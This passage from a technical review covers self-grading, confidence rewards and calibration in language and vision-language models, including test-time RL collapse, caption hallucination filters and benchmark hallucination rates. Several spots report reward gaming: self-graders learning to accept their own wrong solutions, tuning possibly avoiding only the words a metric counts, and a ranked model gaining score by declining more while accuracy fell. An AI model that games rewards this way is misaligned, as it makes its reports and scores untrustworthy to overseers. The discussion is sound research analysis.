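Test-time training can also make a model more accurate than its original majority vote. He and colleagues report that the most frequent of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of questions before training. After TTRL, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. (They name AIME 2024 as the test, but 68.1% is the score that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) If every question had kept its original winning answer, as the theorem assumes, accuracy couldn't have risen above about 51%. Training on some questions must therefore have changed the winning answers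 to others. The theorem applies to each question separately, so it can't predict such effects.

### Collapse as a test of a model

He and colleagues also measure how quickly models fail, using the Model Collapse Step, which is the number of training steps before reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, the model gives nearly every response the wrong reward, which happens when its answers agree with each other and are almost all wrong. They tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, and the measure predicted those gains better than a common test based on repeated sampling.

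In the faster version of the test, the seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Running it on all of them took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training. Someone has to supply true answers for the test, because He et al. define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the one the true answer would give. They nevertheless say that the test needs no true answers.

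Size alone didn't prevent collapse. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter version. Earlier training mattered more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a reasoning model's outputs, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout training, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell almost to zero by step 200.

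### Rewarding the model's own check

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are much easier to check than to find. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such puzzles. After the model wrote a solution, they prompted it again to check whether the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target, and to reply "True" or "False".

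The reward must have been this verdict rather than a program's calculation, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. A program's reward would have been right every time, but the reported reward accuracy fell at around step 200, then recovered and settled a little above 0.5. Even so, the share of correct solutions kept rising, and both models did much better than when the reward was average log-probability.

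A reward can be wrong almost half the time and still help training. Suppose 30% of solutions are right, and the model accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct in only 56.5% of cases, but a right solution still receives an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.60, so GRPO will tend to favour the right ones. The reward helps because the model can partly tell right solutions from wrong ones for the same puzzle. Training could erode this ability by teaching the model to write wrong solutions that it accepts.

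The checking prompt also mattered. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B improved with only one of the two prompts tested. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

The model gave the verdict in this experiment, so the reward was a self-grade. The experiment supports the conclusion that a self-grade requiring a calculation can work better than one that measures only how probable the response was. This conclusion is narrower than that of He and colleagues, who present the experiment as support for external rewards, such as those from a compiler or a proof checker, whose reliability doesn't depend on the model.

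### Attempts to prevent collapse

Several newer methods try to make the vote more reliable. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, give a response more weight if the probability gap between its top two candidate tokens stays steady. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards the information in less frequent answers, some of which may be right. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a winning answer only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to verify the votes. This can overturn a popular wrong answer, but it brings in evidence from outside the model.

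Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong votes. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and a wrong one 40%, the wrong one may win a vote of eight by chance. If the percentages are reversed, the wrong answer is the model's most common one, and a larger vote makes it more likely to win. Their method makes training more cautious when the result depends on chance, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They don't try to correct the second kind of error, because a model generally can't identify it without outside supervision.

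Lu and colleagues tried to improve self-certainty instead. An average can hide uncertain steps, so their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response by certainty and compares responses at several levels, from the most certain tokens to the least certain. A response earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Responses too short for the comparison don't count, which removes one easy way to earn a reward. The table shows average accuracy on 12 tests of mathematics and science:

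| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Intuitor, best version | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| TTRL, best version | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| SIF, final version | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| SIF, best version | 26.9% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| True answers, best version | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The "best version" is the one with the highest validation accuracy during training, so choosing it requires true answers. Lu and colleagues therefore put SIF at a disadvantage when they compared its final version with the best version of Intuitor, but SIF still scored higher on all three models. SIF's accuracy still declined somewhat on Qwen3-1.7B, where its final version was 1.3 points below its best. SIF also beat training on true answers for both Qwen models. Confidence can't contain more information about correctness than the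 true answers do, so SIF's advantage there probably came from how each reward affected the model's general way of solving problems, or from a weak set-up for the run with true answers.

The same tendency to collapse appears in ordinary prose. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that a confidence reward pushed writing models towards predictable, formulaic text. They added a bonus for words that became more probable when the model trained on good writing, and reduced the bonus for words that were already near certain. On LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, one model's score rose from 83.1 before reinforcement learning to 84.5 with the confidence reward alone and 86.3 with the correction. The method needs a collection of good texts. Language models judged the writing, so the scores don't measure whether the claims became more accurate.

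A small number of true answers may help more than a better confidence reward. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems. The best method without labels, TTRL, averaged 42.7% on mathematics tests, while training with all the labels averaged 46.7%. GeoMin, which had labels for 10% of the problems, averaged 47.9%. It filters out unreliable votes by comparing the model's internal activations on unlabelled problems with those on verified right and wrong responses.

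Yang and colleagues also tested these methods on a lender's task of predicting credit limits, with 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. They scaled the scores so that using the labelled cases alone gave 100. Adding the unlabelled cases with majority votes or an entropy reward lowered the score to 97, while adding them with GeoMin's filter raised it to 114.

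## Vision-language models: checking captions against the image

A model that has written a biography can check most of its dates only against its own memory, but a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can check its description of a photograph against the photograph itself. If it has written that there is a clock on the wall, it can process the image again and answer a question about the clock alone. This is still a self-grade, because the same model writes the description and checks it.

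### Counting false objects

Most of this research concerns one type of claim, that a certain object is in the picture, because such claims are easy to label. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, records which of 80 kinds of object each picture contains. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects in a caption with that record. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

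If one caption mentions five real objects and another mentions four real ones and a clock that isn't there, CHAIR$_s$ is 50% and CHAIR$_i$ is 10%. A model can improve both scores by mentioning only the most obvious objects. AMBER, a similar test with its own images, therefore also measures coverage, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

POPE tests object recognition with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a clock in the image?", instead of captions. Half the questions are about absent objects. These are chosen at random in one version, from objects common across the image collection in another, and from objects that often appear with those in the image in the third, "adversarial" version.

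CHAIR's labels are sometimes wrong. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) found that the standard program mistakes the colour orange for an object, reads "seated" as a seat, and counts the dog in "no dog". These three mistakes accounted for 127 of the 440 objects it marked as false in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. CHAIR also ignores colours, numbers, positions and any object outside its vocabulary.

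### Asking about one object at a time

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test of whether a model can catch false objects in its own captions by checking the image again. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, captioned 500 COCO images. For each false object in the captions, the researchers asked the model whether the object was in the image, and deleted it from the caption if the model answered no. This cut the share of captions with a false object from 49.0% to 36.0%. The share of mentioned objects that were false fell by five percentage points, to 9.3%.

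Of every 1,000 objects mentioned, 143 were false. For that share to fall to 9.3%, the model must have denied about 55 of the 143, or 39%. But the test asked only about false objects, so a model that answered no to everything would have got a perfect score, and we can't tell how many of the 857 real objects this model would also have denied.

Wang and Lai measured how often models deny real objects. They asked four open models about every kind of object in their captions, on 1,000 COCO and 160 AMBER images. The models denied between 1% and 9% of the real objects, depending on the model and the images. At those rates, the filter in the pilot would delete between 9 and 77 real objects to remove 55 false ones.

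LLaVA did better in Wang and Lai's test than in the pilot. It denied 62% of the objects it had falsely mentioned on COCO and 58% on AMBER. Qwen3-VL-8B denied 62% and 44%, respectively. Wang and Lai read the answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and counted only the first mention of each object, which may explain part of the difference from the pilot.

The probability of "yes" is a version of P(True), and it ranked objects well. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 across the four models and two sets of images, compared with about 0.75 for P(True) on claims in biographies. Having the image to check against seems to help a great deal, although the presence of an object is also simpler to judge than most facts about a person's life.

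Models still have more trouble rejecting objects they invented than absent objects that someone else chose. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B had 89.9% precision and 79.1% recall on adversarial POPE. Half the objects in that test are absent from the images, so these figures imply that the model said yes to only about 9% of the absent ones. Yet it said yes to about 40% of the false objects from its own captions. LLaVA also denied 21% of the real objects in POPE, but the models rarely denied real objects they had mentioned themselves, presumably because they had already recognized them.

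Including the preceding caption text makes the check slightly worse. When Wang and Lai put the caption so far before the question, the share of their false objects for which LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, while their answers about real objects hardly changed. The models still answered no for most of the false objects they had rejected without the caption. Their earlier text therefore only partly explains why they write things they would deny when asked.

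### Dropping objects that the model denies

Wang and Lai built a filter that works while the model writes. Whenever a new object appears, the program asks about it. If the probability of "yes" is too low, it goes back to the point before the word, bans the word and lets the model continue. The user chooses roughly what share of objects to refuse. The program then finds the threshold from earlier answers, without correctness labels. These are the results on 500 COCO images, leaving out the three kinds of counting error:

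| Model | Share refused | False objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 422 | 1,232 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20% | 204 | 1,176 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 17 | 821 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 313 | 1,212 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20% | 84 | 1,165 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | 21 | 1,018 |

At 20%, the filter removed half of LLaVA's false objects and almost three quarters of Qwen's, and each model lost less than 5% of its real ones. The stricter settings removed nearly all the false objects, but LLaVA lost a third of its real ones. The full method, CLOSE, combines the probability of "yes" with a second score from the model's internal activations. This score is also trained without correctness labels, though Wang and Lai did use labels to choose which layers to read. At 20%, CLOSE reduced LLaVA's false objects further, to 177, and kept 22 more real ones.

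The filter can also shift errors to objects outside the vocabulary it checks. In one example, the filter blocked "toaster" and the model wrote "blender" instead, which was also false but not in the official vocabulary. On 500 AMBER images, filtering by the official vocabulary raised the number of false objects outside it from 153 to 210. Filtering with a much larger vocabulary reduced the total number of false objects from 312 to 9, but also removed 24% of the real ones.

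### Good ranking on an unreliable scale

Probabilities with an AUROC above 0.9 can still be miscalibrated. To refuse 35% of the objects, Wang and Lai needed a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. An object marked "99%" in Qwen's caption would therefore be one of its more doubtful claims. Like Model B in the earlier example, Qwen ranks its claims well, but its probabilities tell a reader little about how likely each claim is to be true.

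Such extreme values can hide the ranking. On AMBER, 55% of Qwen's probabilities rounded to exactly 1 at the usual numerical precision, and Wang and Lai had to use a higher precision to recover the order. In what may be a similar case, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 general questions about images with an average token confidence of 0.999 but was right only 55.6% of the time, an ECE of 0.443. The paper concludes that these scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. That is true of a filter with any ordinary threshold, but differences beyond the third decimal place might still contain information.

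Some models also lean towards "yes". *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,077 yes-or-no questions about the common ground between two speakers with different maps. With both maps in view, the model's ECE was 0.094 when the right answer was yes and 0.403 when it was no. With text alone, the figures were 0.263 and 0.235, so the maps seem to have made the model more inclined to say yes. Splitting the questions by correct answer exaggerates the calibration problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model with good reason to expect "yes" would look overconfident on the questions where the answer was no. Overall ECE improved with the maps, from 0.249 to 0.174.

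### What models state about their confidence

Stated confidence is worse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, asked four open models to rate possible answers to POPE questions. They then trained the models on images in which they had blurred the relevant object with random noise. The more noise they added, the lower the confidence the model had to state. Imitation of these examples came first, followed by a form of preference tuning. The ECE was:

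| Model | Random, before | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.412 | 0.477 | 0.395 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.070 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.180 | 0.379 | 0.240 |

For three of the four models, objects likely to appear with the real ones were harder to rate than random objects. Training helped every model but left large errors in most of them. The training targets came from the amount of noise rather than from how often the model was right, so training did not tie a stated confidence of 70% to an accuracy of 70%.

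Qwen2-VL's starting accuracy on the adversarial questions was only 4%, which looks odd because guessing would give about 50%. Zhao and colleagues took the highest-rated answer as the model's choice. Qwen2-VL may have rated "yes" and "no" equally, with ties counted as wrong. An ECE close to 0.5 would fit that explanation, because if the model gave both answers full confidence, one of the two ratings would always be wrong.

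The other measurements of stated confidence cover whole answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested ten models on sets of questions about images and video. On Visual SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had ECEs of 0.085 and 0.069, compared with 0.275 for GPT-4.1 and 0.371 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Both o3 and o4-mini can work with the image while they reason. On MathVision, which has mathematics problems with diagrams, only o3's ECE stayed near 0.1, and o4-mini's rose to 0.327.

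Xuan and colleagues also gave the models the same content as a picture or as text, such as a function shown as a graph or written as a formula. Nine of the ten models were worse calibrated with pictures. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the ECE was 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text. Some of the problems were harder for the models as pictures, so part of the gap probably arises because accuracy fell while stated confidence stayed about the same.

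Training can reduce these errors. *VL-Calibration* (2026) has the model give separate confidence scores for its visual perception and its reasoning, and uses reinforcement learning to improve both. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, report an ECE of only 0.081 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way. But they found that the confidence of a 4-billion-parameter version depended little on its own description of the image. When they replaced that description with a different one, the confidence scores stayed nearly the same in 82–90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the model without this training. Hiding the whole description and chain of reasoning raised confidence slightly.

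Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on problems of a given difficulty, without checking the answer in question. Their replacement test is limited because the model still had access to the image, so it could have had good reason to ignore a changed description. Stronger evidence is that more than half of the trained model's responses contained remarks such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but its confidence did not systematically fall after them. For self-grading, asking a separate question about each object is safer than asking for a confidence score at the end of the answer.

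### Training on the second look

Chen and colleagues turned their pilot into a training method called OSCAR. It builds captions sentence by sentence with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that judges a move by where it leads:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence.
2. For each candidate, the model looks at the image and answers whether the sentence mentions an object that isn't there. The probability of "No" is the sentence's self-grade.
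3. The model completes the caption from that point, and a program compares its objects with the dataset's record of what the image contains. If any object is missing from the record, the caption earns nothing. Otherwise it earns a score for logic, fluency and lack of repetition.
4. The search passes the result back to the earlier sentences and explores the more promising branches further.

The value of a candidate sentence is

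$$P(\text{"No"}\mid\text{image, sentence})+\begin{cases}\text{quality}/10 & \text{if the record contains every object}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose one sentence has a self-grade of 0.9 but leads to a caption with an invented clock, while another has a self-grade of 0.8 and leads to a clean caption of quality 7. Their values are 0.9 and 1.5, so the second sentence ranks higher despite its lower self-grade.

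DPO then trains the model to prefer the best complete caption over the worst, and the best sentence at each step over its worst alternative. Each round used 120,000 such pairs, and the updated model produced the pairs for the next round:

| Model | CHAIR$_s$ | CHAIR$_i$ | AMBER coverage | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% | 14.3% | 49.6% | 85.9% |
| After one round | 32.0% | 9.7% | 46.0% | 86.0% |
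| After three rounds | 27.6% | 8.2% | 45.7% | 86.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8% | 11.8% | 50.9% | 86.7% |
| After three rounds | 5.4% | 2.6% | 47.6% | 87.3% |

The improvement is large, especially for the 13-billion-parameter model, and the captions lost only three or four points of coverage. But OSCAR needs labels, because its outcome reward uses the true object lists. Those lists use the same COCO categories as CHAIR, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the words that CHAIR counts. On AMBER, which has its own annotations, the share of the smaller model's captions with a hallucination fell from 31.2% to 17.2%, which suggests that most of the gain is real.

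Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one round:

| Reward | Tree search | CHAIR$_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 49.0% |
| Self-grade only | No | 46.7% |
| Self-grade only | Yes | 45.6% |
| Outcome only | Yes | 44.0% |
| Both | Yes | 32.0% |

The self-grade alone improved the model by 3.4 points, a fifth of the full improvement. It helped far more when combined with the outcome reward, lowering CHAIR$_s$ from 44.0% to 32.0%. One possible reason is that the outcome reward can only reject a whole caption, while the self-grade can identify the faulty sentence. It is hard to explain why a comparison method with what the paper describes as the same hallucination reward, but a simpler search, reached 38.4%, much better than the self-grade alone.

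### Captions from a stronger model

Training a model to imitate a stronger model's captions can make it hallucinate more. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 10,000 image descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B. On AMBER, the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7%, and the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 7.6% to 9.2%. POPE scores fell, and they fell further with more training data. Training on the same number of captions chosen by OSCAR lowered the two AMBER figures to 15.4% and 4.5%.

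Chen and colleagues argue that the teacher describes details too small for the student to see, so the student learns to guess. This is plausible, but longer captions could explain much of the increase. In Wang and Lai's tests, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote more than three times as much per COCO image as LLaVA. On AMBER, Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated in 60.1% of its captions, although its share of false objects was the same as LLaVA's. A student that wrote captions as long as the teacher's would hallucinate in about 60% of them even if it saw no worse than before. The lower POPE scores are better evidence for guessing, since caption length can't affect them.

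### Other ways to grade a caption

Calibrated Self-Rewarding, which Yiyang Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, also grades captions sentence by sentence and trains with DPO in several rounds. Each grade combines the probability that the model gave the sentence with a score from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. The CLIP score has most of the weight. "Calibrated" here means that the image score corrects the model's preference for fluent text, not that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR$_s$ fell from 48.8% to 21.0% and CHAIR$_i$ from 14.9% to 6.0%. The method doesn't use lists of the objects actually in the image, but it isn't pure self-grading, because the reward includes CLIP.

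RLAIF-V, by Tianyu Yu and colleagues, comes closest to grading atomic claims. A model splits each response into claims and turns them into yes-or-no questions, which an open model answers from the image. A response loses a point for each claim the grader rejects, and DPO trains the model toward the responses that lose the fewest points. When a much larger 34-billion-parameter model graded LLaVA-1.5-7B's claims, object hallucinations fell by 80.7%. In another experiment, a 12-billion-parameter model graded its own claims and also improved considerably, which suggests that the yes-or-no check can support training without object lists.

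Alqahtani and colleagues used outside models to validate preference pairs. They started with 8,386 existing pairs of a better and a worse description, and accepted a pair if either Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or GPT-4o mini judged the better description more faithful to the image. If both rejected it, LLaVA rewrote the better description and GPT-4.1 mini checked the new version. They used the remaining 8,062 pairs to train with a variant of DPO that requires a wider margin between the two descriptions when the worse one contains a serious error.

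CHAIR$_s$ fell from 53.0% to 36.0%, but ordinary DPO on the unchecked pairs brought it down to 37.7%. If the test had its usual 300 images, the difference is five captions. A stricter version of the check did worse, at 40.3%. Both the pairs and the loss changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the checkers' effect, but it gives little reason to think they helped much. The original pairs came from detailed outside feedback, which may have left few errors for the checkers to find.

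The newest approach, *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the model describe an image twice, once with an enlarged view of the important region and once with that region partly erased. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first description. A second kind of pair contrasts a clean image with a noisy one. Nobody grades the descriptions for truth, so the method relies on clearer views producing truer text. The researchers report better results than strong methods trained on human feedback. They also add a "calibration loss", but it ties the text to the visual input and does not concern the model's confidence.

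### Missing measurements after tuning

The published results for OSCAR, Calibrated Self-Rewarding, RLAIF-V and Alqahtani and colleagues' method include hallucination counts and tests of general ability, but not the ECE or Brier score of the tuned model's confidence. The nearest substitute is POPE, which measures whether a model's yes-or-no answers are right but not how confident the model was. OSCAR raised the F1 score on POPE by less than one point, and Alqahtani and colleagues' training lowered it by 0.3 points on the adversarial version. The models' ability to recognize objects therefore stayed about the same, while their captions changed a lot.

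Zhao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on how RLAIF-V affects calibration. As a comparison for their noisy images, they trained Qwen2-VL on an unaltered set of AI feedback, apparently the one released with RLAIF-V. The model's stated confidence on adversarial POPE did not improve. They used a different model and training method from RLAIF-V, so the result doesn't settle the question.

POPE could also miss a fall in the share of errors that the model catches, the change that matters most for repeated self-grading. Training a model on its second look at the image should mainly remove the false objects that it then denies, and leave those that it reports both times. Suppose a model invents 100 objects and denies 62 of them, as LLaVA did on COCO. If training removes 50 of the 62, its captions would be much better, but the model would deny only 12 of the remaining 50 false objects, or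 24%. Repeating Wang and Lai's questions on captions from before and after OSCAR would show whether this happens.

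## What tests of released models show

Many of the experiments so far have used open models, whose token probabilities anyone can read. Outsiders usually get only text from leading commercial models, so tests of those models mostly record whether a model guesses or says it doesn't know when it is unsure.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis, measures this directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, for which GPT-5 generated 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. The model being tested has no search tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

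A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the responses into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader counts "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

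The rate is roughly the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not get right. A vague answer like "25" lowers the rate as much as declining does.

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. The autumn results come from two announcements, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

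| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | 17 November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% | 17 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 50% | 28 October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | 28 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 28 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 28 October |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Argon's highest available setting was "high" (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). At the end of October, Google still offered both Gemini models only to selected users.

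### From rates to wrong answers

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, which makes about five wrong answers per hundred questions. For Opus 5.5, the announcement gives a net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If $A$ is the share of correct answers, then

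$$A-0.5\,(1-A)=0.48$$

and $A$ is about 0.65. That fits the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where Opus 5.5 at a different effort setting scored 66%. So Opus knew more of the answers than Carbon did, but it also gave about 17 wrong ones per hundred questions.

Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. The net score subtracts one point for each. The table also applies the penalties of 3 and 9 that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA. The scores for those penalties are approximate, because they come from rounded figures:

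| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |

Carbon comes first at the two lower penalties and Argon at the highest. Excluding partial answers, about 96% of Argon's answers were right, 93% of Carbon's and 79% of Opus's. Kalai and colleagues tested four models from late 2025, and all four scored below zero at a penalty of 3, though on different questions. Older results on AA-Omniscience itself were also much worse. In November 2025, the best net score among 36 models was 4.8, and Jackson and colleagues found only three models above zero. GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong.

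### Why a low rate isn't good calibration

Two models can have identical, perfectly calibrated confidence and very different hallucination rates. Suppose that Model X and Model Y both face 100 questions. On 40 of them, each model has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 60 it has a 30% chance. Both models' confidence scores match these chances exactly. Model X answers everything, while Model Y declines whenever its confidence is below 0.5:

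| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| Model Y | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |

The models differ only in which questions they answer. Model Y could also be badly calibrated without any change in its rate. If it wrote "100% sure" beside each of its 40 answers, its stated confidence would be ten points too high, but its rate would still be 6%.

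Filtering claims by confidence may also help less when a model already declines often, because the model may have withheld the doubtful answers that the filter would have removed. Model X's confidence scores can separate its safer answers from its doubtful ones, but Model Y's answers all have a confidence of 0.9, so its scores can't help identify the four that are wrong.

A model that knows little can still have a very low rate, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard in June 2026, at 1%.

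The rate can also change a lot while knowledge hardly changes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% at max effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. This is some evidence of discrimination, because a model that started declining questions at random would have lost many right answers too. However, GPT-6 Astra may know more than its predecessor, which could hide such losses.

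It is harder to tell whether a cautious model is too cautious. Argon gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about half of the questions. If it had guessed, it might have got 5% of these right, or 45%, and the published figures fit either case. Testers could find out by asking the questions again and requiring an answer.

The scoring gives developers a reason to care whether their models decline to answer. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of language models, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that declined every question would get a third of the points available for AA-Omniscience. Given Carbon's results, one more guess would raise its combined score only if the guess had at least a 58% chance of being right. HLE-Diamond, another test in the index, still counts only right answers.

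### Direct measurements of calibration

HLE-Diamond is a shorter, revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in early 2025. The original release did measure calibration, asking each model to state a confidence between 0 and 100% with its answer. The leading models of the time had errors above 70% on a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. They answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly, so the errors mostly reflect high confidence in wrong answers.

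Calibration error on this test can fall just because accuracy rises, as with the models that Leng and colleagues trained, so newer figures mean little without the accuracy. The early result agrees with one from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI researchers built in 2024. They also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and found that the models consistently overstated it.

More recent calibration figures come from decision models, a type of product that spread in 2026. A decision model picks from a fixed list of options, such as sending a customer's message to billing or to technical support, and returns a probability for each one. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists products from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. Because users receive the probabilities, anyone with labelled examples can check them.

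Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had TypeSafe's model Jev assign each message to one of 77 categories. When Jev gave its choice a probability of 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time, but at probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7 it was right only 44% of the time. Fitting a single temperature to 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. A company could safely automate the most confident decisions, but a probability of 65% would overstate Jev's chance of being right. Saha also warns that many users accept every decision with a probability above 0.5 without testing whether that threshold suits their task.

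In November 2026, Artificial Analysis made calibrated confidence part of the main score in its ranking of decision models. If $p$ is the probability of the chosen answer and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question earns

$$50\left(1+c-(p-c)^2\right)$$

points, according to Artificial Analysis. This is the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues, moved to a scale from 0 to 100. A right answer at full confidence earns 100 points, a wrong one at full confidence earns none, and any answer given a probability of zero earns 50.

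A model's combined score can rise even as its answers become less reliable. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reports that Subquadratic's model Snap 1.3 took first place in December. Its Brier score improved to 0.14, from 0.17 for the previous version. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose because it declined more often. It attempted 22% of the questions instead of 50% and gave fewer wrong answers, but its accuracy also fell from 9% to 2%. If accuracy counts all questions, as it does elsewhere in this ranking, the share of attempts that were right fell from about 18% to 9%.

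### What outside tests can't see

Decision models grade options supplied by a user, whereas a self-grade has to judge the model's own text. If a company hides a language model's token probabilities, outsiders can't calculate P(True) or repeat OpenAI's published before-and-after comparison for GPT-4. They also can't tell whether a model's stated confidence is poor because the model lacks the information or because it fails to express it. That distinction mattered when Ni and colleagues found better confidence scores in a model's activations.

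The questions are also short. On AA-Omniscience, a model that is uncertain about a date can decline the whole question and miss only the point for that question. When writing a biography, it has to choose whether to leave out the date, give only the decade, or include a guess alongside eleven correct facts. Hallucination rates on short questions don't measure how well it makes that choice.

*Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports Google figures showing that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon's hallucination rate was almost three times Argon's. Google's figure counts errors but doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether Carbon could identify which of its remaining claims were doubtful. Developers seldom publish confidence scores for individual claims. The closest evidence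 is still Bouchard and colleagues' work on older commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o, whose stated confidence separated true claims from false ones only moderately well.
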